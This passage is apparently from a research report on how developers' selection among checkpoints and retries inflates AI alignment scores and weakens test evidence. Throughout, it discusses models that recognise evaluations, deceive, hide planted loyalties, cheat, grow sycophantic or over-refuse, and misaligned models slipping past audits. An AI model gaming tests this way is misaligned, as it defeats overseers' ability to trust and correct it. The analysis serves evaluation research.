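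A language model was then optimized against a small reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, it wrote *n* replies and the software kept the one the small model rated highest. In reinforcement learning, the small model's rating was the reward. As optimization increased, the small model's rating kept rising, but the large model's rating rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-*n* sampling, the large model's rating followed

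rating = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the small model. The rating peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at *d* = α/β, which corresponds to four times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 replies, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more training data generally delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the small models were barely better than chance.

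The decline also rules out the regressional effect as a full explanation. Gao and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the goal and both follow bell curves, the expected goal is a fixed share of the measured lead. This share is the same ratio of variances as a test's reliability. A higher rating should therefore always predict a better reply, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Something else, such as an extremal effect, must have caused the fall.

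Later theory points to the distribution of errors as one possible cause. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the error follows a bell curve. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Picking a slightly lower score would then give a better result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) draws the same distinction and classifies the effects by strength.

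Divergence is a poor way to compare selection with training, because a model can change in many ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to produce both the improvement and the later decline. Divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, and with the logarithm of *n* in best-of-*n* sampling. When they compared the methods at equal ratings from the small model, the two curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

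We can't tell from the curves when choosing among checkpoints becomes harmful, because best-of-*n* picks one reply to one prompt, while a developer picks a whole model. One choice among 16 checkpoints applies 1.84 nats of selection pressure, at the low end of the range that Gao and colleagues explored.

### Recipes tuned on one test and on several

Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence about recipes. Their automated researchers knew the names of the benchmarks and saw the models' scores, but never saw the test items. The benchmarks could therefore influence the models only through the automated researchers' choices, much as when a developer tunes a recipe without training on the test.

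When the agents tuned on a single benchmark, they found recipes that suited that test. One team tried to make a model resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in the data that the model processes. Its best recipe closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark it was tuned on. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same recipe widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively.

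Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents tuned recipes, each team on a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On the tests the teams had not used, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

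A gain of 70% on about 200 items is far too large to be luck, and it would probably have held up on new items from the same benchmark. It didn't carry over because the recipe fixed something specific to that benchmark.

In the main experiments, each team had several benchmarks to improve, and its score was the geometric mean of the gains, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But some of these unseen benchmarks were closely related to the ones used for tuning. The unseen test for power seeking used different games from the same collection, and the one for privacy used another part of the same benchmark. The gains in the audits described earlier are stronger evidence because those audits used newly invented scenarios.

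How much the last part of the climb helped is less clear. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran 100 audits on each. The audit score goes from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
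| Method near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the safety gain came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and moving from there to the top added little or nothing. Audit scores didn't clearly get worse at the top, which is where overoptimization would lower them. But four methods per failure are too few to tell whether the scores levelled off or kept improving slowly.

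### When refusing more raises the score

The same study clearly shows selection favouring an unwanted trait. Twelve agents spent a week working to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in GLM-4-32B. Each version went through 548 audit conversations. The researchers expected that refusing harmless requests would be the easiest way for a model to look safe, so they rejected any version that refused them significantly more often than the original model.

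About one in five scored versions (69 of 340) failed this check. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6 on a combined measure of improvement, and the best rejected version scored 48.0. Every version that scored between them also failed the refusal check. A developer who selected by the safety score alone would have released a model that refused too much.

A second run on Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Of its 227 versions, 84 failed the refusal check, including all 12 that scored higher than the eventual winner. The four highest scorers had also become somewhat worse at school arithmetic. The winner passed the refusal check by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale, so luck may have decided that result.

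These runs also included a check for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the 32B run, 63 of the 73 rejected versions failed only the refusal check, so at most ten could have failed for becoming more aware of tests. At least in this run, selecting hard for good audit scores seldom produced models that visibly recognised the audits more often. The judge rated awareness from the conversations, so it could have missed a model that recognised the test without saying so.

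### Choosing among one to 16 answers

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines another setting where developers select, *consistency training*, in which a model learns to behave alike across similar situations, often by training on its own answers. Several versions of the method generate multiple candidate answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

Africa and Mani prove that if answers with higher scores are more likely to be misaligned, picking the highest-scoring of *k* answers raises the rate of misalignment, and raises it further as *k* grows. The rate falls if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be misaligned, and stays the same if the score is unrelated to misalignment. A developer can check which case applies by grouping candidates by score and counting the misaligned ones in each group.

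The researchers trained open models to misbehave, applied consistency training, and measured the change. In one experiment, they tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidate answers with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on its tasks. Using a single answer, which means no selection, gave the best or nearly the best result. Cheating fell by 22 percentage points with one method and by 17 with another. Adding candidates produced no steady trend. When the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by score, the share of misaligned answers usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups.

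Africa and Mani conclude that training on the model's own text caused most of the change, whichever answers the method selected, except in the case of sycophancy. Training on a single unscored answer per prompt changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points, while training on the answer the model was most confident in raised it by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. Sycophancy also rose when they used a separate reward model to choose the answers. They favour the explanation that agreeing with the user is a stable habit that appears in similar form across many answers, whereas cheating varies a great deal.

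This fits the condition that an unwanted trait must already be common, because the models were sycophantic before consistency training began. The effect was strong in base models but nearly absent in models that had already been through ordinary post-training, so it may be small in a finished assistant.

The experiment with 16 answers is weak support for relaxed views about choosing checkpoints. It selected among answers that became training data, rather than among checkpoints, and it varied the number of candidates for only one model and one kind of misbehaviour. Its scores measured things such as the model's confidence, whereas an alignment score is designed to track good behaviour. The relationship between score and behaviour should therefore usually be more favourable when a developer selects by alignment score, except where a trait such as over-refusal or test recognition raises the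 score.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is the trait that worries researchers most, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test it recognises. Anthropic studied this closely in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and found that the model refused or remarked on the suspicious set-up in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, particularly when the scenario was unusual or implausible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 16.6% of its scenarios, against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1.

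Whether a model recognises a test seems to affect its result. Apollo Research saw no strategic deception from an early snapshot, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models, but the snapshot referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of cases. In at least some tests, it was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being tested, and Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the low deception rate.

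Anthropic also compared the internal activity of an early snapshot with that of the final model, using a method that splits a network's activity into features people can interpret. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among those that had grown most on tests of misalignment. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more, mainly by going along with harmful requests. Even in the worst case, it was no more misaligned by their measures than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Awareness of being tested therefore explains some, but not all, of the improvement over those models.

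Anthropic didn't fully understand where the awareness came from. It suspected its own training, which it had extended to cover more behaviours similar to the ones in its tests. Consistent with this, the model made the same kind of remark in training environments about high-stakes decisions, and its awareness increased during training. But when the UK institute asked the model directly whether a situation was a test, it did no better than earlier models. The ability may already have been there, and training may have made the model act on it more often.

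None of this shows that selection played a part. The final snapshot had more training than the early one and had also been through whatever selection Anthropic did along the way, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of training and selection. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra has the same problem.

Selection could still have contributed. Apollo's results suggest that more aware snapshots would get better alignment scores. If snapshots from the same stage of training also differ in awareness, a developer who ranks them by score will tend to keep the more aware ones. To find out whether they differ, a developer would have to measure awareness in the snapshots it rejected as well as in the one it released.

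## Whether a passed test still counts as evidence

A passed test may be good evidence of alignment, even though selection can leave a developer with a model that passed by luck, or one that does well on the test but behaves no better in real use. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones, and choosing among finished models by their results doesn't necessarily change that.

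### Discarding failures and training them away

In 2025, alignment researchers debated a short argument for this view. In its example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but most are bad, so only 10% of attempts succeed. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, there are equally misaligned models with slightly different parameters that pass.

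The developer could add a penalty for failing the test to training. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the penalty, and for a misaligned model the shortest route probably leads to a nearby model that passes the test but is still misaligned. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay near 10%. The claim about the shortest route is a judgement, since nobody can calculate the route in advance.

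Alternatively, the developer could save the test for the end, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea. Of 1,000 models made this way, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned, and 90 from each group would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The number of earlier failures doesn't change this, because the discarded models had no influence on the one that passed.

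Bayes' rule gives the same result for any numbers:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. A penalty in training moves the ratio towards 1, while discarding models that fail leaves it at 9.

The result depends heavily on how common aligned models are. The table compares the test described above with a weaker one, which 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned models pass:

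| Attempts that produce an aligned model | Average attempts until a pass, good test | Chance that the passing model is aligned, good test | Same chance, weaker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 50% | 18% |
| 1% | 9.3 | 8% | 2% |

If almost no attempt works, discarding failures is a slow way to find a misaligned model that passes.

The release gate in the running example is nearly as good as the imagined test, at least for telling a model with a true failure rate of 3% from one with 5%. The 3% model passes 77% of the time and the 5% model about 10%. If one attempt in ten produced the 3% model and the others produced the 5% model, 46% of the models that passed would have the 3% rate.

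Keeping the first model to pass a test that 18% of models pass applies about 2.5 bits of selection pressure, close to the 2.6 bits from taking the best of 16. Discarding more failures adds no pressure, because the fortieth model tried has to meet the same requirement as the first.

### When attempts succeed or fail together

The least realistic assumption in this arithmetic is that the attempts are independent draws. The same people train every version, using similar data and similar ideas about what makes a model behave well. Alignment may be fairly easy, so that many of their ideas work, or so hard that almost none do.

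Suppose there are even odds between a world in which half of all attempts produce an aligned model and a world in which 1% do. The test is the good one from before. In the easy world a model passes half the time, and in the hard world about 11% of the time, so every failure makes the hard world more likely:

| Attempt that passes | Chance of the easy world, just before that attempt | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
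|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 75% |
| Second | 36% | 67% |
| Third | 24% | 57% |
| Fifth | 9% | 34% |
| Tenth | 0.5% | 10% |

If the attempts were independent, with the same average success rate of 25.5%, the figure would be 75% in every row. The test is equally good in every row, and the figure changes only because the number of failures changes the estimate of how often attempts succeed.

A developer who always continues until something passes will get a pass in both worlds, so a reader who learns that the model passed, but not on which attempt, has no evidence about which world it is. The chance that the model is aligned is then the average of the chances in the two worlds, 90% and 8%, or about 49%. If the reader also knew the attempt number, the chance would be 75% for a pass on the first attempt and 34% for a pass on the fifth.

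Failures can also make a later pass more convincing. Suppose we know that 10% of attempts produce an aligned model, but we think the test is equally likely to be the good one or a worthless one that 90% of all models pass, aligned or not. A model that passes on the first attempt has only a 17% chance of being aligned, because a worthless test would very probably have given the same result. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 35%. If the first four fail and the fifth passes, the chance is back to 50%, because a worthless test would almost never fail four models in a row.

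A string of failures therefore lowers confidence in the training and raises confidence in the test. The net effect depends on which of the two was more in doubt.

### When the developer learns from failures

The argument also assumes that developers pick the next idea from the list at random, whatever went wrong with the last model. In practice, they look for the cause of a failure and change the training to remove it, which can alter both quantities in the formula. The change can raise the share of aligned models by fixing the underlying problem, or raise the pass rate of misaligned models by fitting them to the test.

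In the examples below, 90% of aligned models pass throughout:

| | Share of aligned models | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Repair that mostly works | 30% | 30% | 48% | 56% |
| Repair that only suits the test | 10% | 60% | 63% | 14% |

The developer can observe only the share of all models that pass, which rises after both repairs and rises more after the useless one. The good repair leaves the developer better off than no repair as long as fewer than about 39% of misaligned models pass.

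By the same reasoning, training directly against a test is sometimes better. If the penalty raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer would get an aligned model more often than by discarding failures. But every model would pass, so a pass would no longer be evidence of alignment, and the developer would need other evidence to know that the training had worked. Such an improvement seems most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to get around the test and its habits are still forming.

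Many practices fall between a penalty in training and a fresh start. A developer can search automatically for recipes with high scores, or can read the failed transcripts and change one dataset. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied searched for high-scoring recipes. Their gains on a single benchmark, which didn't carry over to others, resemble the bottom row of the table, while their gains on several benchmarks at once look more like the middle row.

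The test can become weaker even without any repair if later models know more about it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give an example in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). An AI agent that writes an evaluation for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could see the name. If the pass rate of misaligned models rose by five points with each attempt, from 10% on the first to 30% on the fifth, a pass on the fifth attempt would imply a 25% chance of alignment instead of 50%.

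### A bar or a maximum

The developer in the argument accepts the first model that passes, but many developers may want the model with the highest score. When luck is the only complication, a higher score is always better evidence. In the running example, a model with a true failure rate of 3% is about 2.4 times as likely as one with a rate of 5% to fail exactly 14 of 400 scenarios, and about 59 times as likely to fail exactly 8.

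That changes if a few candidates have a trait that helps them score well on the test. Suppose 10% of candidates have a true failure rate of 3% and 89% have a rate of 5%. The last 1% recognise the test and fail only 0.5% of its scenarios, but misbehave in real use. A developer who accepts the first candidate with 14 failures or fewer has about a 6% chance of picking a model that recognises the test. For a developer who tests 100 candidates and takes the best, the chance is more than 60%, because at least one of the 100 probably has the trait and such a model will nearly always get the best score.

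Accepting any model that passes a set threshold, without ranking those that pass, is safer than it looks. It ignores some information about which model is best, but a very rare trait stays rare among the models that pass.

### Audit, rewind and retry

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Sam Bowman, builds a strategy for aligning AI systems around the level of human experts on this kind of trial and error. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter in a bowling alley. Bowman thinks it unlikely that anyone will understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a particular attempt will work. He proposes to catch the failures instead:

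1. Fine-tune a pretrained model with ordinary methods.
2. Audit it at several points, using many methods in parallel.
3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the cause in the training data, the logs or earlier checkpoints.
4. Rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, change it and try again.
5. Stop when the model appears to be well aligned, or change plans if attempts keep failing in the same way.
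6. Keep monitoring the model after release, and go back to step 3 if a serious warning sign appears.

The strategy works only if the loop reaches a model without warning signs after reasonably few attempts and that model is very likely to be aligned.

Bowman concedes that every time the developer finds a warning sign, adjusts the training and tries again, it applies some selection pressure in favour of models that the tests can't catch. A model that passes only after many loops may be a misaligned one that evades the audits. Anthropic has since treated this as a risk to assess for particular models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on "Risks of contamination or 'Goodharting'" among its evidence about training.

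Bowman thinks the number of loops that is too many depends on the quality and variety of the tests. A developer with excellent versions of all the methods he has in mind, including behavioural tests, inspection of the model's internal activity and monitoring of its written reasoning, could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. An unlucky developer with only two or three of these methods could fail after a handful of loops. He adds that the number also depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with, which makes any estimate uncertain.

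### What the estimate rests on

The essay contains no calculation behind "thousands" or "a handful", but a simple one gives similar figures. Consider the worst case, in which every attempt produces a misaligned model. Suppose each test catches a fixed share of misaligned models and the tests miss independently of one another. The loop then goes wrong as soon as one model gets past all of them:

| Tests | Share of misaligned models each test catches | Chance of a wrong pass within 5 loops | Within 100 loops | Within 1,000 loops |
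|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | 58% | 32% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 | 58% | 3% | 42% | over 99% |
| 6 | 90% | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Two or three mediocre tests become unreliable within a handful of loops, while six good ones stay reliable for thousands. Six mediocre tests would last perhaps 20 loops, with a 10% chance of a wrong pass. This may be enough in practice, since a developer that had to discard dozens of large models would have other reasons to stop. One is that, by the earlier arithmetic, a long run of failures shows that the training ideas are bad.

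**The quality of the tests.** The 58% comes from an experiment in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

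The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the tested model continued outside the usual chat format. Several tools for inspecting the model's internals helped on some versions but did worse overall than the best tool, and one made the agent's results considerably worse.

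The success rate also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool exposed over 80% of the models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Its advantage was modest for models trained on example conversations, and nearly disappeared when those models had also gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. That training penalised admissions under hostile questioning and did not directly involve the investigator's tools. Training against one kind of detection can therefore weaken others, which is the danger in step 4 of Bowman's loop.

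We can't assume that a real audit would have the same rates. A small model did the investigating, and the researchers had planted the behaviours. The agent also knew there was something to find, which auditors of a new model don't. The experiment also doesn't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless model, and the ratio of pass rates depends on that too.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that different methods caught different behaviours. The agent found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 investigations when it used ordinary conversation, and in 41 when it used summaries of conversations from the auditing tool Petri. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare 60 times with ordinary conversation but 37 times with Petri. This supports Bowman's preference for many methods over one good one.

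But the table above assumes that the tests miss misaligned models independently. Suppose 1% of misaligned models have a trait that gets them past all six tests, such as recognising when they are being tested. Even if each test independently catches 90% of the rest, the chance of a wrong pass within 100 loops rises from 0.01% to 63%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared trait.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that dependence between pieces of evidence is normal in alignment research and hard to see. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a model isn't scheming. Together the papers would be very reassuring if they were independent, but they are closer to one piece of evidence if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave. The dependence can come from shared methods, from human reviewers with the same biases, or from AI researchers that share parameters and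 training data. It can also appear suddenly, for instance when a new model becomes able to influence its own training and all the results that ruled this out fail together.

Comparing the tests two at a time may not reveal the problem. Suppose tests A and B each miss half of all misaligned models, independently, and test C misses a model exactly when A and B give the same result. Any two tests look independent, because both miss the same quarter of the models. But all three together also miss a quarter, whereas three independent tests would miss an eighth.

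Bowman calls his lines of defence "largely-independent" and proposes to check this by having researchers who know all the tests try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes every one. If they succeed, the tests are inadequate, but he regards failure as only indirect evidence that the tests are adequate, since the researchers will have tried few of the many possible misaligned models.

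Bowman's main evidence that audits work is a trial described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective. Four teams who weren't told the objective then investigated the model using its training data, tools for reading its internal activity, and ordinary questioning. Bowman concludes that several independent methods can reveal things about a model that ordinary tests don't, but he notes that the circumstances were favourable. The trial also involved only one model.

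He also wrote that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. Claude Mythos Preview, a year later, provided mixed evidence for this claim. Anthropic learned how serious the early version's worst behaviour was only through internal use. Later lines of defence are supposed to work this way, but by then the model was already acting on the company's systems.

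Bowman lists signs that would call the whole set of tests into question, such as a model that reasons carefully about how to evade them, or one that misbehaves in a staged scenario while the tools that examine its internal activity show nothing unusual. He expects the strategy to stop working once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because the models might then find ways past the tests that no human attacker would have tried.

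### Inflated scores and good evidence

Inflation concerns the size of a score, while how strongly a pass counts as evidence depends on which models could have passed. A pass can therefore be strong evidence even if the score is inflated, or weak evidence even if it is not.

Suppose a developer trains 16 models with different recipes, and four have a true failure rate of 1% while the other 12 have a rate of 10%. On 400 scenarios, the best-scoring model will fail about two, so its published failure rate will be about 0.5%, half the true rate. But a model with a true rate of 10% would fail about 40 scenarios and has practically no chance of failing only two. Readers can therefore be almost certain that the developer released one of the good models, but they should not rely on the published figure to judge whether its true failure rate is below 0.7%.

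Suppose a developer trains a single model, tests it once on 10,000 scenarios and publishes the result. There was no selection, so the score isn't inflated, and the standard error is tiny. Each scenario asks the model, in different words, whether it has any hidden loyalties. The models in the AuditBench experiment had such behaviours and seldom admitted them after being trained not to confess. They would score close to 100 on this test, and so would a model without hidden loyalties. Another 10,000 questions of the same kind would confirm the score but leave the probability that the model is aligned almost exactly where it was before the test.

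OpenAI added a caution of this kind to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it. The company wrote that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should weigh that absence together with the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

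## Practices that limit or reveal the inflation

A developer can keep selection from inflating a test's score by leaving that test out of its decisions until the end. If it can't, it can correct the score or publish enough about its choices for others to judge the score.

### A held-out gate

A held-out gate is a release gate whose scenarios the developer runs for the first time on the finished model. This removes the winner's curse and the effect of repairs aimed at particular scenarios, but it doesn't catch a model that recognises tests. The developer also learns of faults when they are most expensive to fix.

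As nostalgebraist acknowledged, a developer who repairs the model after a failure has let the test guide the training. The obvious fix is to use a new pool of scenarios for each attempt, so a developer who wants to be able to continue after four failures needs five pools. Each pool also has to be larger than it would be for a single attempt, because every attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass.

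Suppose the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of ever passing a model with a true failure rate of 5%, and wants a model with a true rate of 3% to pass any one attempt 80% of the time. With *k* attempts, it can allow each an error of 5%/*k*. The standard formula for the size of a pool is then

*n* ≈ ( *z* × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97) )² / 0.02²

where *z* is the number of standard errors that matches the allowed error (1.64 for 5%, 2.33 for 1%) and 0.84 is the figure that matches 80%.

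| Failures the developer can survive | Error allowed per attempt | Scenarios, new pool for each attempt | Scenarios, one pool and bare verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 630 | 630 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,630 | 810 |
| 4 | 1% | 5,300 | 1,060 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 12,400 | 1,240 |

Surviving four failures with new pools would take nearly five times as many scenarios as Anthropic's behavioural audit contains.

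The last column shows an arrangement that needs fewer scenarios, in which the people who run the gate tell the developers only whether the model passed. Before the second attempt, the developers know only that their first model failed on the pool. They would have built the same second model if the first had failed on any other pool, so the particular scenarios did not influence it. The same holds for every later model. The models are in effect fixed in advance, so the chance that at least one bad model passes is at most the sum of the bad models' individual chances of passing, even if every attempt uses the same scenarios.

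Reporting more detail requires more scenarios. If the people who run the gate also name which of five kinds of behaviour was worst, there are five possible second models, 25 possible third models, and 781 possible models over five attempts. Dividing the 5% among all of them requires a pool of about 2,400 scenarios, still less than half of what five separate pools would need.

The drawback is that the developers must fix a fault without being told what it is. Withholding the details is hard to defend if the gate has found something dangerous, and hard to enforce between colleagues. Among the arrangements that large developers have described, Google's assurance evaluations come closest to this practice, with the development team receiving only general findings.

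A held-out gate also slightly lowers the published failure rate if the developer publishes only passes. With the earlier gate of 14 failures in 400, a model with a true failure rate of 3% will average 10 or 11 failures when it passes, instead of 12. Publishing the result of every attempt avoids this.

### Training on few tests and keeping the best back

Few developers could hold back every test, and a test is useless if nobody acts on its results. In discussions in 2025 and 2026, alignment researchers therefore proposed deciding for each test how hard a developer may optimise against it. Putting the test's result into the training reward applies the most pressure. Trying many recipes and keeping those that score well applies less, and finding and correcting the cause of a bad result applies less still. Treating a bad result as a sign that the whole approach has failed applies the least. Under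 the proposal, developers would train on almost none of the tests, use some to choose between recipes, and reserve the best and most laborious ones to detect such a failure.

A simple calculation supports saving the strongest test for the final gate. Suppose 90% of misaligned models fail a strong test and half fail a weak one, while aligned models pass either test 90% of the time. The developer uses one test to guide repairs and the other as the final gate. After the repairs, every model passes the test that guided them. If the repairs raise the share of aligned models to 30% whichever test guides them, a model that passes the strong test at the gate has a 79% chance of being aligned, compared with 44% for a model that passes the weak test there. The strong test may also be the better guide for repairs, but using it that way would have to raise the share of aligned models to 68% to match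 the result of saving it for the gate.

The calculation assumes that the two tests measure different things. If the reserved test uses the same judge and the same style of scenario as the others, a recipe that scores well on the others will probably score well on it too. When the tests differ, a reserved one can be very informative. The jailbreak recipes that Chen and colleagues' agents tuned on one benchmark gained nothing on the others, so reserving any of the others would have revealed that the gains did not carry over.

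Under this scheme, the developer must work without its best diagnostic tool during training, and the rule is easy to break near a deadline. Once the alarm has led to a repair, the developer needs a new alarm.

### Publishing the choices

Disclosure doesn't make a score less inflated, but it allows readers to estimate by how much:

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
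| Which tests influenced a choice | Separate the scores that selection may have inflated from the others |
| How many recipes and checkpoints it compared, and how alike their answers were | Estimate the size of the inflation |
| The scores of rejected candidates | Estimate how much of the winner's lead is real |
| How many times it tried each gate | Calculate how often a bad model would have passed |
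| Changes to the judge or the scenarios, with scores before and after | Check whether the changes favoured the new model |

Suppose a system card reports a failure rate of 3.6% on 400 scenarios. If the developer discloses that this was the best of 16 checkpoints whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, a reader can add the 1.4 points calculated earlier to get 5%. That correction assumes that all the checkpoints were equally good. The reader can check this assumption against the other 15 scores, which should have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if it holds. A much wider spread would mean that the checkpoints differed in quality and that the correction should be smaller.

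Developers publish little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of AI companies and gave Cohere, a Canadian developer, zero for describing how often it evaluates its models. Cohere's policy places evaluations "throughout the model development cycle" but gives no frequency. Cohere also received zero on whether outsiders vet its methods or replicate its results.

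Companies have a commercial reason not to publish their failed recipes, because the list would save competitors time and money. Reporting the number of candidates, the tests consulted and the number of attempts at each gate would reveal much less. The most useful single number to report is probably how many times the developer changed the training after looking at a test's results.

Medicine had a similar problem because drug companies could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have published a trial only if the investigators registered it, with its main outcome, before enrolling the first patient. Readers can see which registered trials went unreported and which outcomes the investigators changed. Before training ends, an AI developer could likewise register its release tests, the judge, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed.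 It could keep the scenarios secret and publish a digital fingerprint of the file to prove later that nobody had edited it.

Registration would be weaker protection here than in medicine. A clinical trial needs patients, hospitals and years of work, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it only if it succeeds. A developer can run an evaluation in an afternoon, so it could more easily hide the failures. A trial also tests a fixed treatment, whereas a developer chooses each recipe after seeing how the last one did, so it can't list the candidates in advance. The developer would have to register the final test beforehand and log the search as it happens.

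### Correcting the score: SIREN

Shrinkage and the resampling method of Xu and colleagues correct scores that already exist. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method that uses additional test items instead. They developed it for prompt tuning, the kind of search that Hu and Tang tested, but a shortlist of checkpoints would work in the same way. The method, called SIREN, has six steps:

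1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of items that the search didn't use and divide it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every shortlisted candidate on the scoring half and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Multiply each candidate's score on the held-out half by its weight and add up the results.
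5. Repeat this with ten different random splits and average the ten totals.
6. To estimate the uncertainty, give the items random weights 2,000 times and see how much the average moves. This imitates drawing a new pool without running the search again.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated SIREN in simulations where every candidate had the same true score of about 60% and was tested on 500 items. Reporting the best candidate's score overstated the true score by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50, while SIREN's average error stayed within 0.3 points. When two equally good systems had 50 and three candidates, reporting the best scores ranked the system with 50 higher 94% of the time. In a related simulation with 50 candidates, a conventional 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with about 94% for SIREN's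 interval.

The main experiments used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tuned eleven open models with two tuning methods and four budgets, which gave 176 settings. They compared each reported score with a reference value calculated from a very large number of random splits. The table gives the average difference in percentage points:

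| Subject and tuning method | Best candidate's score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

In 109 of the 176 settings, reporting the best score led to the right conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default instructions. SIREN did so in 167.

These figures overstate SIREN's advantage, because the reference value follows SIREN's own weighting rule. The rule weights each candidate in proportion to *e* raised to the power score/τ, where a lower τ favours high scores more strongly. The main experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, which makes the weights almost equal. For example, two candidates that score 40% and 30% receive weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN therefore estimated something close to the shortlist's average score, which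 is lower than the best candidate's score.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the difference and repeated the comparison, measuring each method against the rule it follows. The average error was then 0.22 points for best-score reporting and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the right answer about tuning in 165 settings. The 0.22 probably underestimates the winner's curse, because the reanalysis treated the observed scores as the true ones, including any luck in the winner's score. Even so, most of the apparent inflation in the first comparison was the gap between the best candidate and the average one.

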